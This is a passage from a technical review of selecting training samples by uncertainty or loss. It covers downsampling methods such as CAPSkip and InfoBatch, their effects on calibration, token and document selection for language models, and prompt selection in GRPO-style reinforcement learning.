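| Selective-Backprop | 0.92 | −0.39 | −0.55 to −0.22 |
| InfoBatch | 1.08 | −0.09 | −0.22 to +0.05 |
| Random dropping with rescaling | 1.08 | 0.00 | −0.23 to +0.23 |
| InfoBatch with CAPSkip | 0.65 | +0.29 | +0.02 to +0.56 |

Random dropping with rescaling skips as many samples as InfoBatch but chooses them at random. It then doubles the weight of the samples that survive the draw. It did exactly as well as an ordinary run of the same length. InfoBatch did no better, so there is no sign that its loss score helped on this task.

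CAPSkip outperformed random dropping by 0.24 points, but the interval for that difference runs from −0.13 to +0.61, so the experiment doesn't settle whether CAPSkip's choice of samples is better than chance. The random control also skipped a different number of samples, and skipped them before the forward pass, so even a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to the choice of samples alone.

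Selective-Backprop did worse than ordinary training, although it used the same fast program as CAPSkip. This may again be partly because it made about a third as many updates as CAPSkip. Choi mentions an earlier negative result by Balles, Archambeau and Zappella (2023), who found that neither selecting by loss nor trying to match the full gradient consistently beat a random subset.

CAPSkip helped less when Choi trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 from scratch. The network made few correct predictions at first, so CAPSkip had fewer samples to drop. It kept about 74 per cent of the samples and reduced the time per run by only 7 to 8 per cent. The estimated time to reach a fixed test accuracy was 1.05 times that of ordinary training, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.20, so the experiment found no clear saving or loss.

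In training from scratch, much of InfoBatch's apparent gain in accuracy came from its learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a limit on gradient size, InfoBatch was 0.43 points more accurate than ordinary training at a learning rate of 0.1. When Choi gave ordinary training the same settings as InfoBatch, its accuracy rose by 0.59 points and the advantage disappeared. InfoBatch still completed its 200 epochs in 30 per cent less time and was an estimated 0.05 points less accurate. That estimate is uncertain by about 0.6 points either way, so the true difference could be a meaningful loss or gain. The comparison was also at equal epochs, not equal time.

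Adding CAPSkip to InfoBatch cut training time by a further 8 to 9 per cent in two experiments. Choi had decided beforehand to accept the combination only if the data ruled out an accuracy drop of more than 0.3 points. Only the first experiment met this condition.

### A study of heart recordings

Dangeti and colleagues also report that their label-aware method gave higher scores from fewer backward samples on three collections of heart recordings, but the evidence is too weak to count here. Their random control kept more samples than the method it was meant to test, and they measure computation in backward samples, which leaves out the time for scoring and filtering. Also, in nearly every row of the results, the MobileNetV2 network's score is 0.969 times the ResNet-18 network's, which would be very unlikely if the researchers had trained the two separately.

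### Reusing forward passes from deployment

Some systems already run forward passes on new data to make predictions. A recommendation service, for example, predicts what a user will click on and later trains on what the user did. In *One Backward from Ten Forward, Subsampling for Large-Scale Deep Learning*, Dong, Jin and colleagues propose recording a small amount of information from each prediction and using it to select training samples.

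Scoring samples with predictions the deployed model already makes would remove most of the extra computation that selection requires. If the system discards the activations, each kept sample still needs a forward and a backward pass in training, so keeping a quarter of the data takes a quarter of the ordinary computation. Random selection takes the same amount, so any gain in accuracy over it would require no extra computation. Entropy would suit this design because the system can compute it as soon as it makes a prediction, whereas it can't compute the loss until it has the label. But the scores would come from a model that may be older than the one in training.

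Dong and colleagues choose the subset whose average loss is closest to that of the whole batch, rather than selecting by uncertainty. They do this so that the subset represents the batch instead of emphasising hard samples. They tested the method on ImageNet, not in a deployed system. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50.

| Share of samples kept | Uniform sampling | Dong and colleagues | Selective-Backprop |
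|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70.7 | 71.0 | 25.5 |
| 25% | 73.9 | 74.4 | 39.4 |
| 45% | 74.3 | 74.5 | 47.7 |

The new method was at most half a point ahead of uniform sampling, and it was slightly behind when 30 per cent of samples were kept. Dong and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs, so these differences could be due to chance. They also solve the selection problem exactly at every step, which takes extra time, but they compare methods only by the share of samples kept, which doesn't account for that time.

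The poor results for Selective-Backprop may not apply to the original method by Jiang and colleagues, which uses the rank of each sample's loss. Dong and colleagues describe it as drawing samples in proportion to their loss, which can let a few samples with very high losses take up much of each update. Loss selection also lowered accuracy much less for a MobileNetV2, which reached 61.6 per cent with a tenth of the samples, compared with 69.2 per cent for uniform sampling.

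## Does it make a model's confidence more or less reliable?

Few experiments have measured calibration under uncertainty-based downsampling. In the most direct one, from 2022, calibration became much worse on CIFAR-100 as the fraction of samples kept shrank, but showed no consistent trend on CIFAR-10. In theory, selection need not harm calibration if it leaves the frequency of each label unchanged for any given input.

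### How selection changes label frequencies

Suppose a dataset contains many samples with practically the same input x, such as similar blurred photographs, and their labels differ. Let p(y | x) be the share of them with label y. Among the samples that a selection rule keeps, the share is

p(y | x, kept) = p(y | x) · p(kept | x, y) / p(kept | x).

A rule that uses only the input is equally likely to keep a given input whatever its label. Choosing uncertain samples this way changes which inputs the model trains on, but not the label frequencies at each input, a property that *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu, 2025) also relies on. A flexible model with ample data can therefore still learn the right probability for every input and be calibrated.

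This holds even if the kept samples contain too many of one class. For example, cats might make up a tenth of the dataset but a fifth of the kept samples, because photographs of cats are often unclear. Among photographs of any particular kind, the share that show cats is still the same as in the full dataset.

A selection rule that depends on the label can change how often each label appears in the training data. Suppose that 90 of every 100 samples at some input have label A and the other 10 have label B. If the rule keeps a quarter of the A samples and all of the B samples, 22.5 A samples and 10 B samples remain. A model trained on these learns to give A a probability of 69 per cent instead of 90 per cent, so it is underconfident.

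Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, give the general formula for two labels. It uses the log-odds, the logarithm of one label's probability divided by the other's:

log-odds after selection = original log-odds + log(a_A / a_B),

where a_A and a_B are the probabilities of keeping a sample with each label. In the example, the original log-odds are log 9 = 2.20 and selection adds log 0.25 = −1.39. The result is 0.81, which corresponds to 69 per cent. If the program knows the two probabilities, it can subtract the shift after training. Importance weights remove it during training, because giving each kept A sample a weight of 4 restores the ratio of 90 to 10. InfoBatch's weights have this effect.

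In downsampling, the chance of keeping a sample usually depends on the model's current error, so the distortion and the model's prediction affect each other. Suppose the program keeps each sample with a probability of 1 minus the model's probability for its true label, and uses no importance weights. In the same example, training settles when the model gives A a probability of 75 per cent. The program then keeps 25 per cent of the A samples and 75 per cent of the B samples. Out of 90 A samples and 10 B samples, it keeps 22.5 and 7.5 on average, so A makes up 75 per cent of the kept samples, which matches the model's prediction. With this rule, the learnt odds are the square root of the true odds. Odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, and a true probability of 99 per cent becomes about 91 per cent.

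An experiment by Choi may show a severe case of this distortion. Using boosted decision trees on six two-label tabular datasets, Choi compared the label-free LACS rule with a version that dropped only the confident predictions that were correct. On a dataset of diabetes patients, the error was 39.8 per cent with all the data and 39.7 per cent with the label-free rule, but 55.6 per cent with the label-aware version. About 30 per cent of the samples that the label-free rule removed from this dataset were confident mistakes. If a rule removes the correct 70 per cent at such inputs and keeps the other 30 per cent, all the remaining labels are the opposite of the usual one. Choi suggests that the make-up of the kept samples caused the failure, though the experiment does not isolate this cause. Dropping only correct predictions did not cause this harm on CIFAR-10, where nearly every image has one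 clear label.

### Why a label-free score can still distort confidence

The argument for label-free scores assumes a model flexible enough to fit every input. A simpler model has to compromise between inputs, and selection changes those compromises, which can make the model overconfident. Suppose the input is a single number x, and the log-odds of label A equal x between −2 and 2 and stay at 2 for all larger values, so the true probability of A never exceeds 88 per cent. Logistic regression can only fit a straight line to the log-odds. If it trains on the uncertain samples between −2 and 2, it fits the log-odds correctly there but predicts A with 98 per cent confidence at x = 4. A selection rule based on entropy would keep dropping the samples near x = 4 because the model's predictions there have low entropy, so their labels would never correct the mistake.

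*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) describes the same problem for methods that keep a fixed part of the score range. It proposes giving every sample some chance of selection and weighting the kept samples accordingly. The paper calls this an "exact calibration protocol", but "calibration" here refers to matching the loss on the full dataset, not to confidence. The protocol did not consistently outperform random pruning.

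The argument also assumes that the score is independent of the label once the input is known. That is true the first time the model scores a sample. After the first epoch, the model has trained on the sample's label, so its prediction has moved towards that label. Two near-identical photographs with different labels can then have different entropies, even though entropy is calculated without the label. If the rule keeps 25 per cent of the samples labelled A and 50 per cent of those labelled B, a true share of 90 per cent for A falls to 82 per cent among the kept samples. The size of this effect in practice depends on how much the network memorises.

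### Maximum-entropy selection on CIFAR

Tata, Gudur and colleagues (2022), in *Can Calibration Improve Sample Prioritization?*, selected training samples by entropy and measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. They trained a ResNet-34 for 200 epochs on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, using every image in the first ten epochs and only the 10, 20 or 30 per cent with the highest entropy in each later epoch. The table shows test results in per cent for ordinary cross-entropy loss.

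| Share kept | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1 | 4.1 | 77.5 | 5.4 |
| 30% | 93.6 | 5.3 | 73.1 | 10.8 |
| 20% | 93.9 | 4.0 | 71.5 | 13.2 |
| 10% | 93.2 | 5.2 | 69.7 | 14.5 |

On CIFAR-100, the ECE almost tripled. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, as networks trained this way typically are, their average confidence equals their accuracy plus the ECE. That sum is 82.9 per cent with all the data and 84.1 per cent with a tenth of it, so using less data lowered accuracy by about eight points but did not lower confidence.

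Tata and colleagues do not report ECE for random subsets of the same size, so their results do not show whether choosing uncertain samples caused the increase. Training on less data may have been enough to raise ECE. They also do not report how much results varied between runs, which makes the small changes on CIFAR-10 hard to interpret.

### Overfitting as an explanation

Overconfidence is common in networks trained on all their data. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) showed that networks of the time were poorly calibrated, whereas a 2005 study had found that older ones were usually well calibrated. One cause is that cross-entropy keeps falling as the probability of the correct label approaches 1, so training continues to raise confidence after the model has classified every training sample correctly.

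Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) connect calibration to overfitting in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*. They found that networks are usually well calibrated on their own training data, and that the difference between test and training expected calibration error (ECE) is no larger than the difference between test and training error. A model that fits its training data much better than new data can therefore be badly calibrated on the new data.

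In one experiment, a vision transformer learned to distinguish cars from trucks using 10,000 images. Early in training, its expected calibration error (ECE) on the test set was below 5 per cent, even though it misclassified more than 20 per cent of the test images. Later, as the training error approached zero, the model became overconfident and its test ECE rose towards its test error. The two converge because a model that is almost 100 per cent confident in every prediction has an ECE about equal to its error rate. If it gets 10 per cent of its predictions wrong, its ECE is about 10 per cent.

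Carrell and colleagues also trained models on fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 images. Across these models, ECE rose roughly linearly with test error. A model that received new images in every epoch stayed well calibrated. Tata and colleagues' results fit this pattern, because accuracy and calibration both held up on CIFAR-10 and both declined on CIFAR-100. If the pattern holds, any selection rule that makes the model overfit, random or not, should also raise its ECE.

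### Training repeatedly on the same samples

Selecting images by entropy could increase overfitting by choosing the same ones repeatedly. Tata and colleagues compared the subsets chosen in consecutive epochs, with 30 per cent of the images kept each time. Subsets chosen by entropy shared far more images than random subsets, which share 30 per cent on average when drawn independently.

When the program keeps a tenth of the data, it can show the model some images far more often than others. With fresh random subsets, each image would appear about 29 times in the 200 epochs, including the warm-up. If the program always chose the same 4,500 images, each would appear 200 times and each of the other 40,500 only ten times.

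*A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025), a survey of methods for choosing training subsets, warns that such uneven selection reduces the effective sample size and makes large models more likely to overfit. A standard measure of effective sample size is

(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i², summed over the samples i,

where w_i is the weight of sample i. Using the number of appearances as the weight, the extreme case above has an effective size of about 9,300 images out of 45,000. The actual figure would be higher, because the chosen images did change somewhat between epochs.

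Repeated training on the same images is a plausible cause of the overconfidence, but selection by entropy limits the repetition. Once the model is confident about an image, the entropy falls and the image tends to drop out of the subset, whereas a fixed random subset keeps the same images throughout. A test could compare selection by entropy with fresh random subsets and with random subsets that overlap as much as the entropy-selected ones do. If the overlapping random subsets raised ECE as much as selection by entropy did, repetition would be the likely cause.

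With ordinary cross-entropy, the selected subsets also contained more images from some CIFAR-10 classes than others, while random subsets were nearly balanced. This imbalance need not affect a flexible model's probabilities, as the earlier derivation shows, but the network may generalise less well on classes it rarely trains on. An average ECE could hide this problem, because overconfidence on one class and underconfidence on another cancel if the predictions fall in the same bin.

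### Label smoothing, mixup and focal loss

Tata and colleagues also combined selection with three techniques that discourage overconfidence during training. Label smoothing replaces the usual target, which gives the correct label a probability of 1, with

(1 − α) · y_k + α / K,

where y_k is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, K is the number of labels and α sets the strength. With α = 0.05 and ten labels, the target is 0.955 for the correct label and 0.005 for each of the others. Pushing the correct label's probability above 0.955 then increases the loss.

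Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion, chosen at random for each blend. If a blend is 70 per cent cat photograph and 30 per cent dog photograph, the target is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". So the model trains on many images for which complete confidence would be wrong.

Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct label. With γ = 3, the factor is 0.125 at p = 0.5 but only 0.001 at p = 0.9, so training does very little to raise the confidence further. Label-aware selection without importance weights lowers confidence in a similar way.

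The table shows the results on CIFAR-100, again in per cent.

| Training method | Accuracy, all data | ECE, all data | Accuracy, 30% kept | ECE, 30% kept | Accuracy, 10% kept | ECE, 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.5 | 5.4 | 73.1 | 10.8 | 69.7 | 14.5 |
| Label smoothing | 77.1 | 4.9 | 72.2 | 3.5 | 68.6 | 5.7 |
| Mixup | 78.7 | 3.6 | 73.6 | 1.5 | 69.1 | 1.2 |
| Focal loss | 78.6 | 3.6 | 71.9 | 1.7 | 65.8 | 1.8 |

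With mixup or focal loss, selection lowered ECE relative to training on all the data, instead of raising it. The overconfidence caused by training on fewer images may have offset a tendency of these techniques to make the model underconfident. Tuning may also have contributed, because Tata and colleagues used different strengths for different kept fractions. Mixup is the most attractive of the three here because it kept accuracy close to that of cross-entropy. It also produced more balanced subsets on CIFAR-10.

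### Does better calibration improve the selection?

Tata and colleagues conclude that calibrated models select better samples. Their main evidence is the lower ECE, but label smoothing, mixup and focal loss also lower ECE when the model trains on all the data. These methods can therefore improve calibration even if the selected samples are no more useful.

Accuracy is a better test of whether calibration improves the choice of samples, and it suggests that it does not. With all the CIFAR-100 data, mixup was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than cross-entropy. With 30 per cent of the data its lead was 0.4 points, and with 10 per cent it was 0.6 points behind. In all 18 combinations of dataset, technique and kept fraction, the technique compared less favourably with cross-entropy under selection than it did on the full data. If calibration had improved the choice of samples, the comparison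 should have become more favourable. The techniques may work less well with little data, so this does not rule out some benefit to selection.

A second experiment better separates selection from training. A larger network, a ResNet-50 already trained with mixup, selected the samples, and the ResNet-34 then trained on them with ordinary cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, this gave better results than using the ResNet-34 to select its own samples.

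| Share kept | Accuracy, own selection | ECE, own selection | Accuracy, ResNet-50 selection | ECE, ResNet-50 selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 73.1 | 10.8 | 75.4 | 9.4 |
| 20% | 71.5 | 13.2 | 75.0 | 9.4 |
| 10% | 69.7 | 14.5 | 71.1 | 9.3 |

The training loss was the same in both cases, so the choice of samples must explain any real difference. But the ResNet-50 was larger and fully trained as well as better calibrated. The experiment can't show that calibration was responsible, because it didn't include a ResNet-50 trained with ordinary cross-entropy for comparison. The results on CIFAR-10 were mixed.

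The second experiment also casts some doubt on repetition as the main cause of overconfidence. If the ResNet-50's parameters stayed fixed, it would have ranked the images similarly in every epoch and so chosen nearly the same ones. Yet the ECE was lower than when the ResNet-34 chose its own samples.

Top-k selection depends only on the order of the scores, so many ways of improving calibration cannot affect it. *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be* (2025) tested this on predictions of materials' formation energy. Multiplying all the uncertainties by a correction factor hardly changed the results of active learning, because the samples stayed in the same order. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant after training, also preserves the order for classifiers with two labels. With more than two labels,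 it can change how samples rank by entropy. LACS and rules with a fixed confidence threshold are more sensitive, because rescaling can move samples across the cut-off.

Calibration should help only when it corrects the ranking of samples by confidence. Bui and colleagues scrambled this ranking on MNIST by multiplying each image's raw outputs by a different random factor. This also made the confidences less reliable, and selecting the least confident images then produced a less accurate model.

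Bui and colleagues' method estimates how badly calibrated the model is on each unlabelled sample by comparing its prediction with the labels of samples that received similar predictions. It requests labels for the samples with the largest estimated error, and breaks ties by choosing the sample the model is least confident about. Exact ties should be rare, so in practice the method selects almost entirely by calibration error. They report lower expected calibration error and higher accuracy than with the standard scores. Using the method for downsampling would probably require labelled data held out of training, because a network that has memorised its training labels looks well calibrated on them.

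*Optimizing Active Learning in Vision-Language Models via Parameter-Efficient Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) reports that its method gives lower ECE than entropy-based selection on four image datasets. But the method also adds a calibration term to the loss, so the comparison has the same weakness as Tata and colleagues' main experiment.

### Removing uncertain samples to improve calibration

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Explicit Regularisation and Dynamic Data Pruning*, Patra, Hebbalaguppe and colleagues (2022) remove the samples with the lowest confidence, which is the opposite of uncertainty-based downsampling. They want a model that makes many reliable predictions above 95 per cent confidence, so that people need to check only the rest. A hospital could use it to label clear radiology images automatically and send doubtful ones to a doctor.

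For each training sample, the program keeps a moving average of the model's confidence,

e_new = κ · c + (1 − κ) · e_old,

where c is the current confidence and κ sets how much it counts. At intervals of several epochs, the program removes the same percentage of samples from every class, starting with the lowest averages. In the published procedure, removed samples never return. Pruning starts only after the model has trained for some time.

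Patra and colleagues combine this with focal loss and a second penalty on the difference between average confidence and average accuracy in each minibatch. The table compares a ResNet-50 trained with the full method to one trained with focal loss alone. Mendeley V2 is a medical image collection, and Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | ECE, focal loss | Test error, focal loss | ECE, full method | Test error, full method |
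|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.3 | 26.6 | 1.7 | 26.6 |
| SVHN | 12.6 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Mendeley V2 | 12.6 | 31.4 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4.4 | 46.8 | 1.4 | 51.3 |

ECE fell on all five datasets, but classification error rose by 1.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 on Tiny ImageNet. Training took 40 per cent less time than with focal loss on those two datasets and 20 per cent less on CIFAR-100.

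The improvement in ECE may have little to do with pruning, because the added penalty directly reduces the gap between confidence and accuracy. The comparison does not include a model trained with the penalty but without pruning. When Patra and colleagues varied how often they pruned on CIFAR-10, ECE was lowest with pruning every 5 epochs, while test error fell as pruning became less frequent. With a smaller ResNet-32, the best intervals were 25 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on CIFAR-100, so more frequent pruning does not always help. With that network, an existing method without pruning had a slightly lower ECE than theirs on both datasets.

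The method produced more high-confidence predictions than focal loss. The share of test images with a confidence of at least 95 per cent was 75 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 60 per cent for focal loss, and 33 per cent on CIFAR-100, compared with 20 per cent. The reported expected calibration error (ECE) for these predictions was only 0.12 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 per cent on CIFAR-100. But with ten equal bins, these predictions all fall in the top bin, so the ECE is just the difference between their average confidence and their accuracy, and overconfidence at 99 per cent could cancel out underconfidence at 95 per cent.

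Patra and colleagues also claim that, for some confidence threshold, their model has at least as many predictions above the threshold as an unpruned model. This is true of any two models, because at a threshold of zero both counts include every test image.

Without the added penalties, removing low-confidence samples could even cause overconfidence. If a network gives lower confidence to samples with the less common label at an ambiguous input, pruning removes those samples first and makes the common label look more certain than it is. The results of Patra and colleagues therefore do not contradict those of Tata and colleagues, since the models with the lowest ECE in both studies were also trained with other techniques against overconfidence.

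### Dropping what a model already knows

Some evidence from fine-tuning suggests that dropping learnt samples could improve calibration. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) divided questions into those a language model could already answer and those it could not. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on sets of equal size with different mixtures of the two. Sets with more known questions led to worse calibration. With known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, whereas with unknown questions the two rose together.

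Simply removing known questions gave less consistent results. When Wang and colleagues deleted 25 per cent of them, ECE improved on one set of science questions, ARC-C, but worsened on another, OBQA. They suggest the best amount to remove depends on the dataset. Deletion also made the training set smaller, whereas the earlier mixtures were all the same size. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that the reliability of language models' confidence scores can change considerably with the number of samples or from one epoch to the next, so it could differ between runs even without any selection.

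Wang and colleagues instead keep the known samples but discourage the model from becoming more confident on them. Their method, CogCalib, treats a sample as known if its loss is below a threshold updated during training. It applies label smoothing or a similar penalty to those samples and ordinary cross-entropy to the rest. For Llama3-8B, this reduced ECE by an average of 57 per cent compared with ordinary fine-tuning, with similar accuracy. Every sample still goes through the backward pass, so CogCalib does not save the computation that downsampling aims to save.

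## Does it work for language models?

Selecting training samples has improved language models in several recent experiments, but few of these show that an uncertainty score saves computation. In the study where entropy helped most, the program still ran nearly the whole backward pass. The clearest savings came from scores based on whether the model's answers were right.

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so it makes about 1,000 predictions on a 1,000-token document, each with its own entropy and loss. In reinforcement learning, the model instead receives a prompt, such as a maths problem, and writes several attempts at an answer, called rollouts. A "sample" can therefore be a document, a token, a prompt or a rollout, and this choice determines what computation selection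 can save.

| What the program selects | Work it can skip | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Backward pass on dropped documents | Scoring every candidate |
| Tokens within a document | Little beyond the final layer | Nearly all of both passes |
| Prompts, before most attempts exist | Generation and update for dropped prompts | A few trial attempts per prompt |
| Attempts, after generation | Update on dropped attempts | Generating every attempt |

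Token selection saves little computation because a transformer, the usual kind of language model, computes each prediction from the tokens before it. The gradient for a kept token therefore passes back through earlier positions, including those whose losses the program dropped.

### Documents in pre-training

Scoring documents with a large model takes a lot of computation. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (Fan and Jaggi, 2023) avoids this by scoring text with a smaller model before the main run. The score is the small model's loss early in training minus its loss late in training, so text ranks high if the small model got much better at predicting it. The main model starts with the highest-ranked quarter or half of the text and gradually moves on to the rest.

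In the best setting, the average loss on held-out text was 3.794, compared with 3.810 for random order. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was about 1.6 per cent lower. Starting with the lowest-ranked text gave a higher loss than random order in every setting. The small model had 82 million parameters and the main one 124 million, and both trained for 10,000 steps, so preparing the scores took about two thirds as much computation as the main run. That fraction would be small with a much larger main model, but Fan and Jaggi did not test one.

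They also report better scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Those scores ranged from 22.9 to 26.9 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so they provide almost no evidence about the method. When Fan and Jaggi ranked all the text together instead of within each source, loss fell on four sources, including Wikipedia, and rose on three, including computer code. *OPUS* (2026) describes a newer approach that selects text at every pre-training step, using held-out text to guide the choice.

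### Loss as a stand-in for uncertainty about tokens

*Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* compares scores for individual tokens during fine-tuning. The researchers estimated each token's epistemic uncertainty with BALD, using 100 dropout passes. Loss followed this estimate more closely than entropy did, while entropy followed aleatoric uncertainty more closely. This is plausible for text because many words can follow "My favourite colour is", and training can't make the next one predictable.

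The researchers therefore use loss as the stand-in for epistemic uncertainty and train in the ordinary way on the quarter of tokens with the highest loss. On the other tokens, the model learns to match the probabilities of a reference model. The loss at each position is

−log p(x_t) for a high-loss token, and

−Σ p_ref(x) · log p(x) for any other token, summed over the vocabulary,

where x_t is the actual next token, p is the model's prediction and p_ref is the prediction of a copy that has already had ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Matching the copy's whole prediction preserves the spread of probability at positions where several words are reasonable.

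The researchers fine-tuned models of one to two billion parameters for one epoch, keeping a quarter of the tokens by loss, by entropy, by the RHO-LOSS score or at random. On AlpacaEval, a set of general questions similar to the training data, a larger language model compared these models' answers with those from ordinary fine-tuning. Only selection by loss consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning by a statistically significant margin. Selecting tokens also worked better than selecting whole documents.

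Training on high-loss tokens alone made the models worse at tasks outside the training distribution, including IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Adding the reference model's predictions for the remaining tokens prevented this decline, and for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2B it improved results both inside and outside the training distribution.

The full method needs an ordinary fine-tuning run to produce the reference copy, then a second run with extra forward passes through that copy. This takes more than twice the computation of the baseline, and the comparison doesn't give the baseline the same amount of computation. The researchers say token selection saves negligible computation for very large models, and they present the method as a way to improve learning.

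### What high entropy means in text

*Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) gives an example of how entropy can mislead in fine-tuning. A filler such as "umm" has high entropy because almost anything could appear in its place, so a rule that selects high-entropy tokens trains on it heavily. A wrong number in a calculation may have low entropy and matter far more. The paper proposes comparing the probability of the correct token with the entropy at that position. Entropy is the loss expected under the model's own predictions, so a loss of 3 nats is unremarkable where the entropy is also 3 but indicates a confident mistake where the entropy is 0.3.

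Other methods compare the model with a second, reference model. RHO-1 (2024), as described in *ssToken* (2025), scores each token by its excess loss, the current model's loss minus the reference model's. RHO-1's developers had noticed that when a well-trained model continues training, the loss stays high on some tokens, stays low on others, and rises or falls on the rest. A high loss alone therefore doesn't show that a token is learnable. According to *ssToken*, such methods have substantially outperformed training on all tokens, unlike the RHO-LOSS score in the fine-tuning comparison above. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) combines entropy with a measure of how far the model's predictions have moved from a reference model's.

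Entropy can also determine which words a BERT-style model has to fill in. The method in *Entropy-aware Masking for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) hides the words the model is least certain about instead of random ones, for the same reason as downsampling.

### When a group of attempts gives no gradient

Much recent training of language models uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard algorithm for this, compares each attempt with the others on the same prompt:

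A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation,

where r_i is the reward of attempt i and A_i is its advantage. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

If all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight are wrong. The group then contributes nothing to the gradient, however much computation it took to generate. For a prompt with success rate p and G independent attempts, the probability of this is

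p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate | Reward variance p(1 − p) | No gradient, 8 attempts | No gradient, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 75% | 0.188 | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.090 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 0.048 | 66% | 3.8% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 92% | 53% |

For a success rate p, the variance is p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², so it peaks at one half and is the same at 5 per cent as at 95 per cent. It measures uncertainty about whether the model will succeed, which is different from the entropy of the model's tokens. It is also label-aware, because computing the rewards requires the right answer.

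Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, connect this variance to the size of the gradient. They assume that all right attempts at a prompt have roughly the same gradient g⁺ and all wrong ones the same gradient g⁻. The group's gradient then has a size of about

(S / G) · |g⁺ − g⁻|,

where S is the sum of the positive advantages. With rewards of 0 and 1, S/G works out as √(p(1 − p)), with p now the share of right attempts in the group. It is 0.5 when half the attempts are right and 0.3 when nine tenths are. A group at 90 per cent therefore has 60 per cent of the maximum, although its variance is only 36 per cent of the maximum. The formula also depends on g⁺ − g⁻, which can differ between prompts with the same success rate.

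### Choosing prompts with a few trial attempts

Dropping a group with no gradient after generation leaves the sum of the gradients unchanged, but by then the program has already paid for the attempts. Kim and colleagues' method, Pilot-Commit, tries to find uninformative prompts earlier. In the runs with 64 attempts per prompt, each step works as follows:

1. Generate 16 pilot attempts for each of 384 prompts.
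2. Keep prompts with a pilot success rate between 12.5 and 75 per cent.
3. Generate 48 more attempts for each of 128 kept prompts.
4. Update the model on all 64 attempts for those prompts.

The range is lopsided because prompts usually become easier during training, so a hard prompt is moving towards a success rate of one half, while an easy one has already passed it. The program permanently removes any prompt whose pilot attempts were all correct, and other prompts outside the range return in a later epoch. To save time, it runs the pilot attempts for one step at the same time as the remaining attempts for another, so a prompt's pilot and remaining attempts can come from slightly different versions of the model.

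Kim and colleagues compared Pilot-Commit with GRPO and DAPO, a GRPO variant that generates the full number of attempts for all 384 prompts and then discards groups without a gradient. The table shows the number of attempts, in millions, that each method needed to reach a target accuracy on maths tests. The 1.5B model used 128 attempts per prompt, and the other models used 64.

| Model | Pilot-Commit | GRPO | DAPO |
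|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 10.57 | 15.97 | 42.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.66 | 2.50 | not reached |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.04 | 1.56 | 2.70 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.15 | 4.10 | 4.92 |

With only 16 attempts per prompt, the advantage over GRPO shrank to at most a factor of 1.4, and sometimes disappeared, because the pilot stage used half of the attempts.

Each step of Pilot-Commit takes longer than a step of GRPO. Kim and colleagues timed the 14B model on 64 graphics cards.

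| Seconds per step | Generation | Update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 106 | 104 | 248 |
| Pilot-Commit | 138 | 115 | 299 |
| DAPO | 280 | 110 | 453 |

Pilot-Commit generates fewer attempts than DAPO but doesn't change the update. It generates 1.5 times as many attempts per step as GRPO, so it saves compute only by needing fewer steps. For the 4B and 8B models, it generates 1.5 times fewer attempts in total than GRPO, which implies about 2.25 times fewer updates and therefore fewer backward passes. For the 14B model, the figures imply that Pilot-Commit takes about 175 steps and roughly 15 hours, while GRPO takes about 500 steps and roughly 34 hours.

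The 14B estimate is the least reliable. According to a note in the paper, GRPO's best accuracy was below the target for this model, but the results show GRPO reaching it. All these figures are also sensitive to chance because they depend on when a run first reaches a peak, as with the time savings reported for Recency Bias.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from favouring prompts the model solves about half the time. When Kim and colleagues removed the 75 per cent upper limit on the solve rate in a test with the 1.5B model, final accuracy hardly changed. Removing the lower limit made it slightly worse. Much of the benefit may come from avoiding prompts the model always solves or almost never solves.

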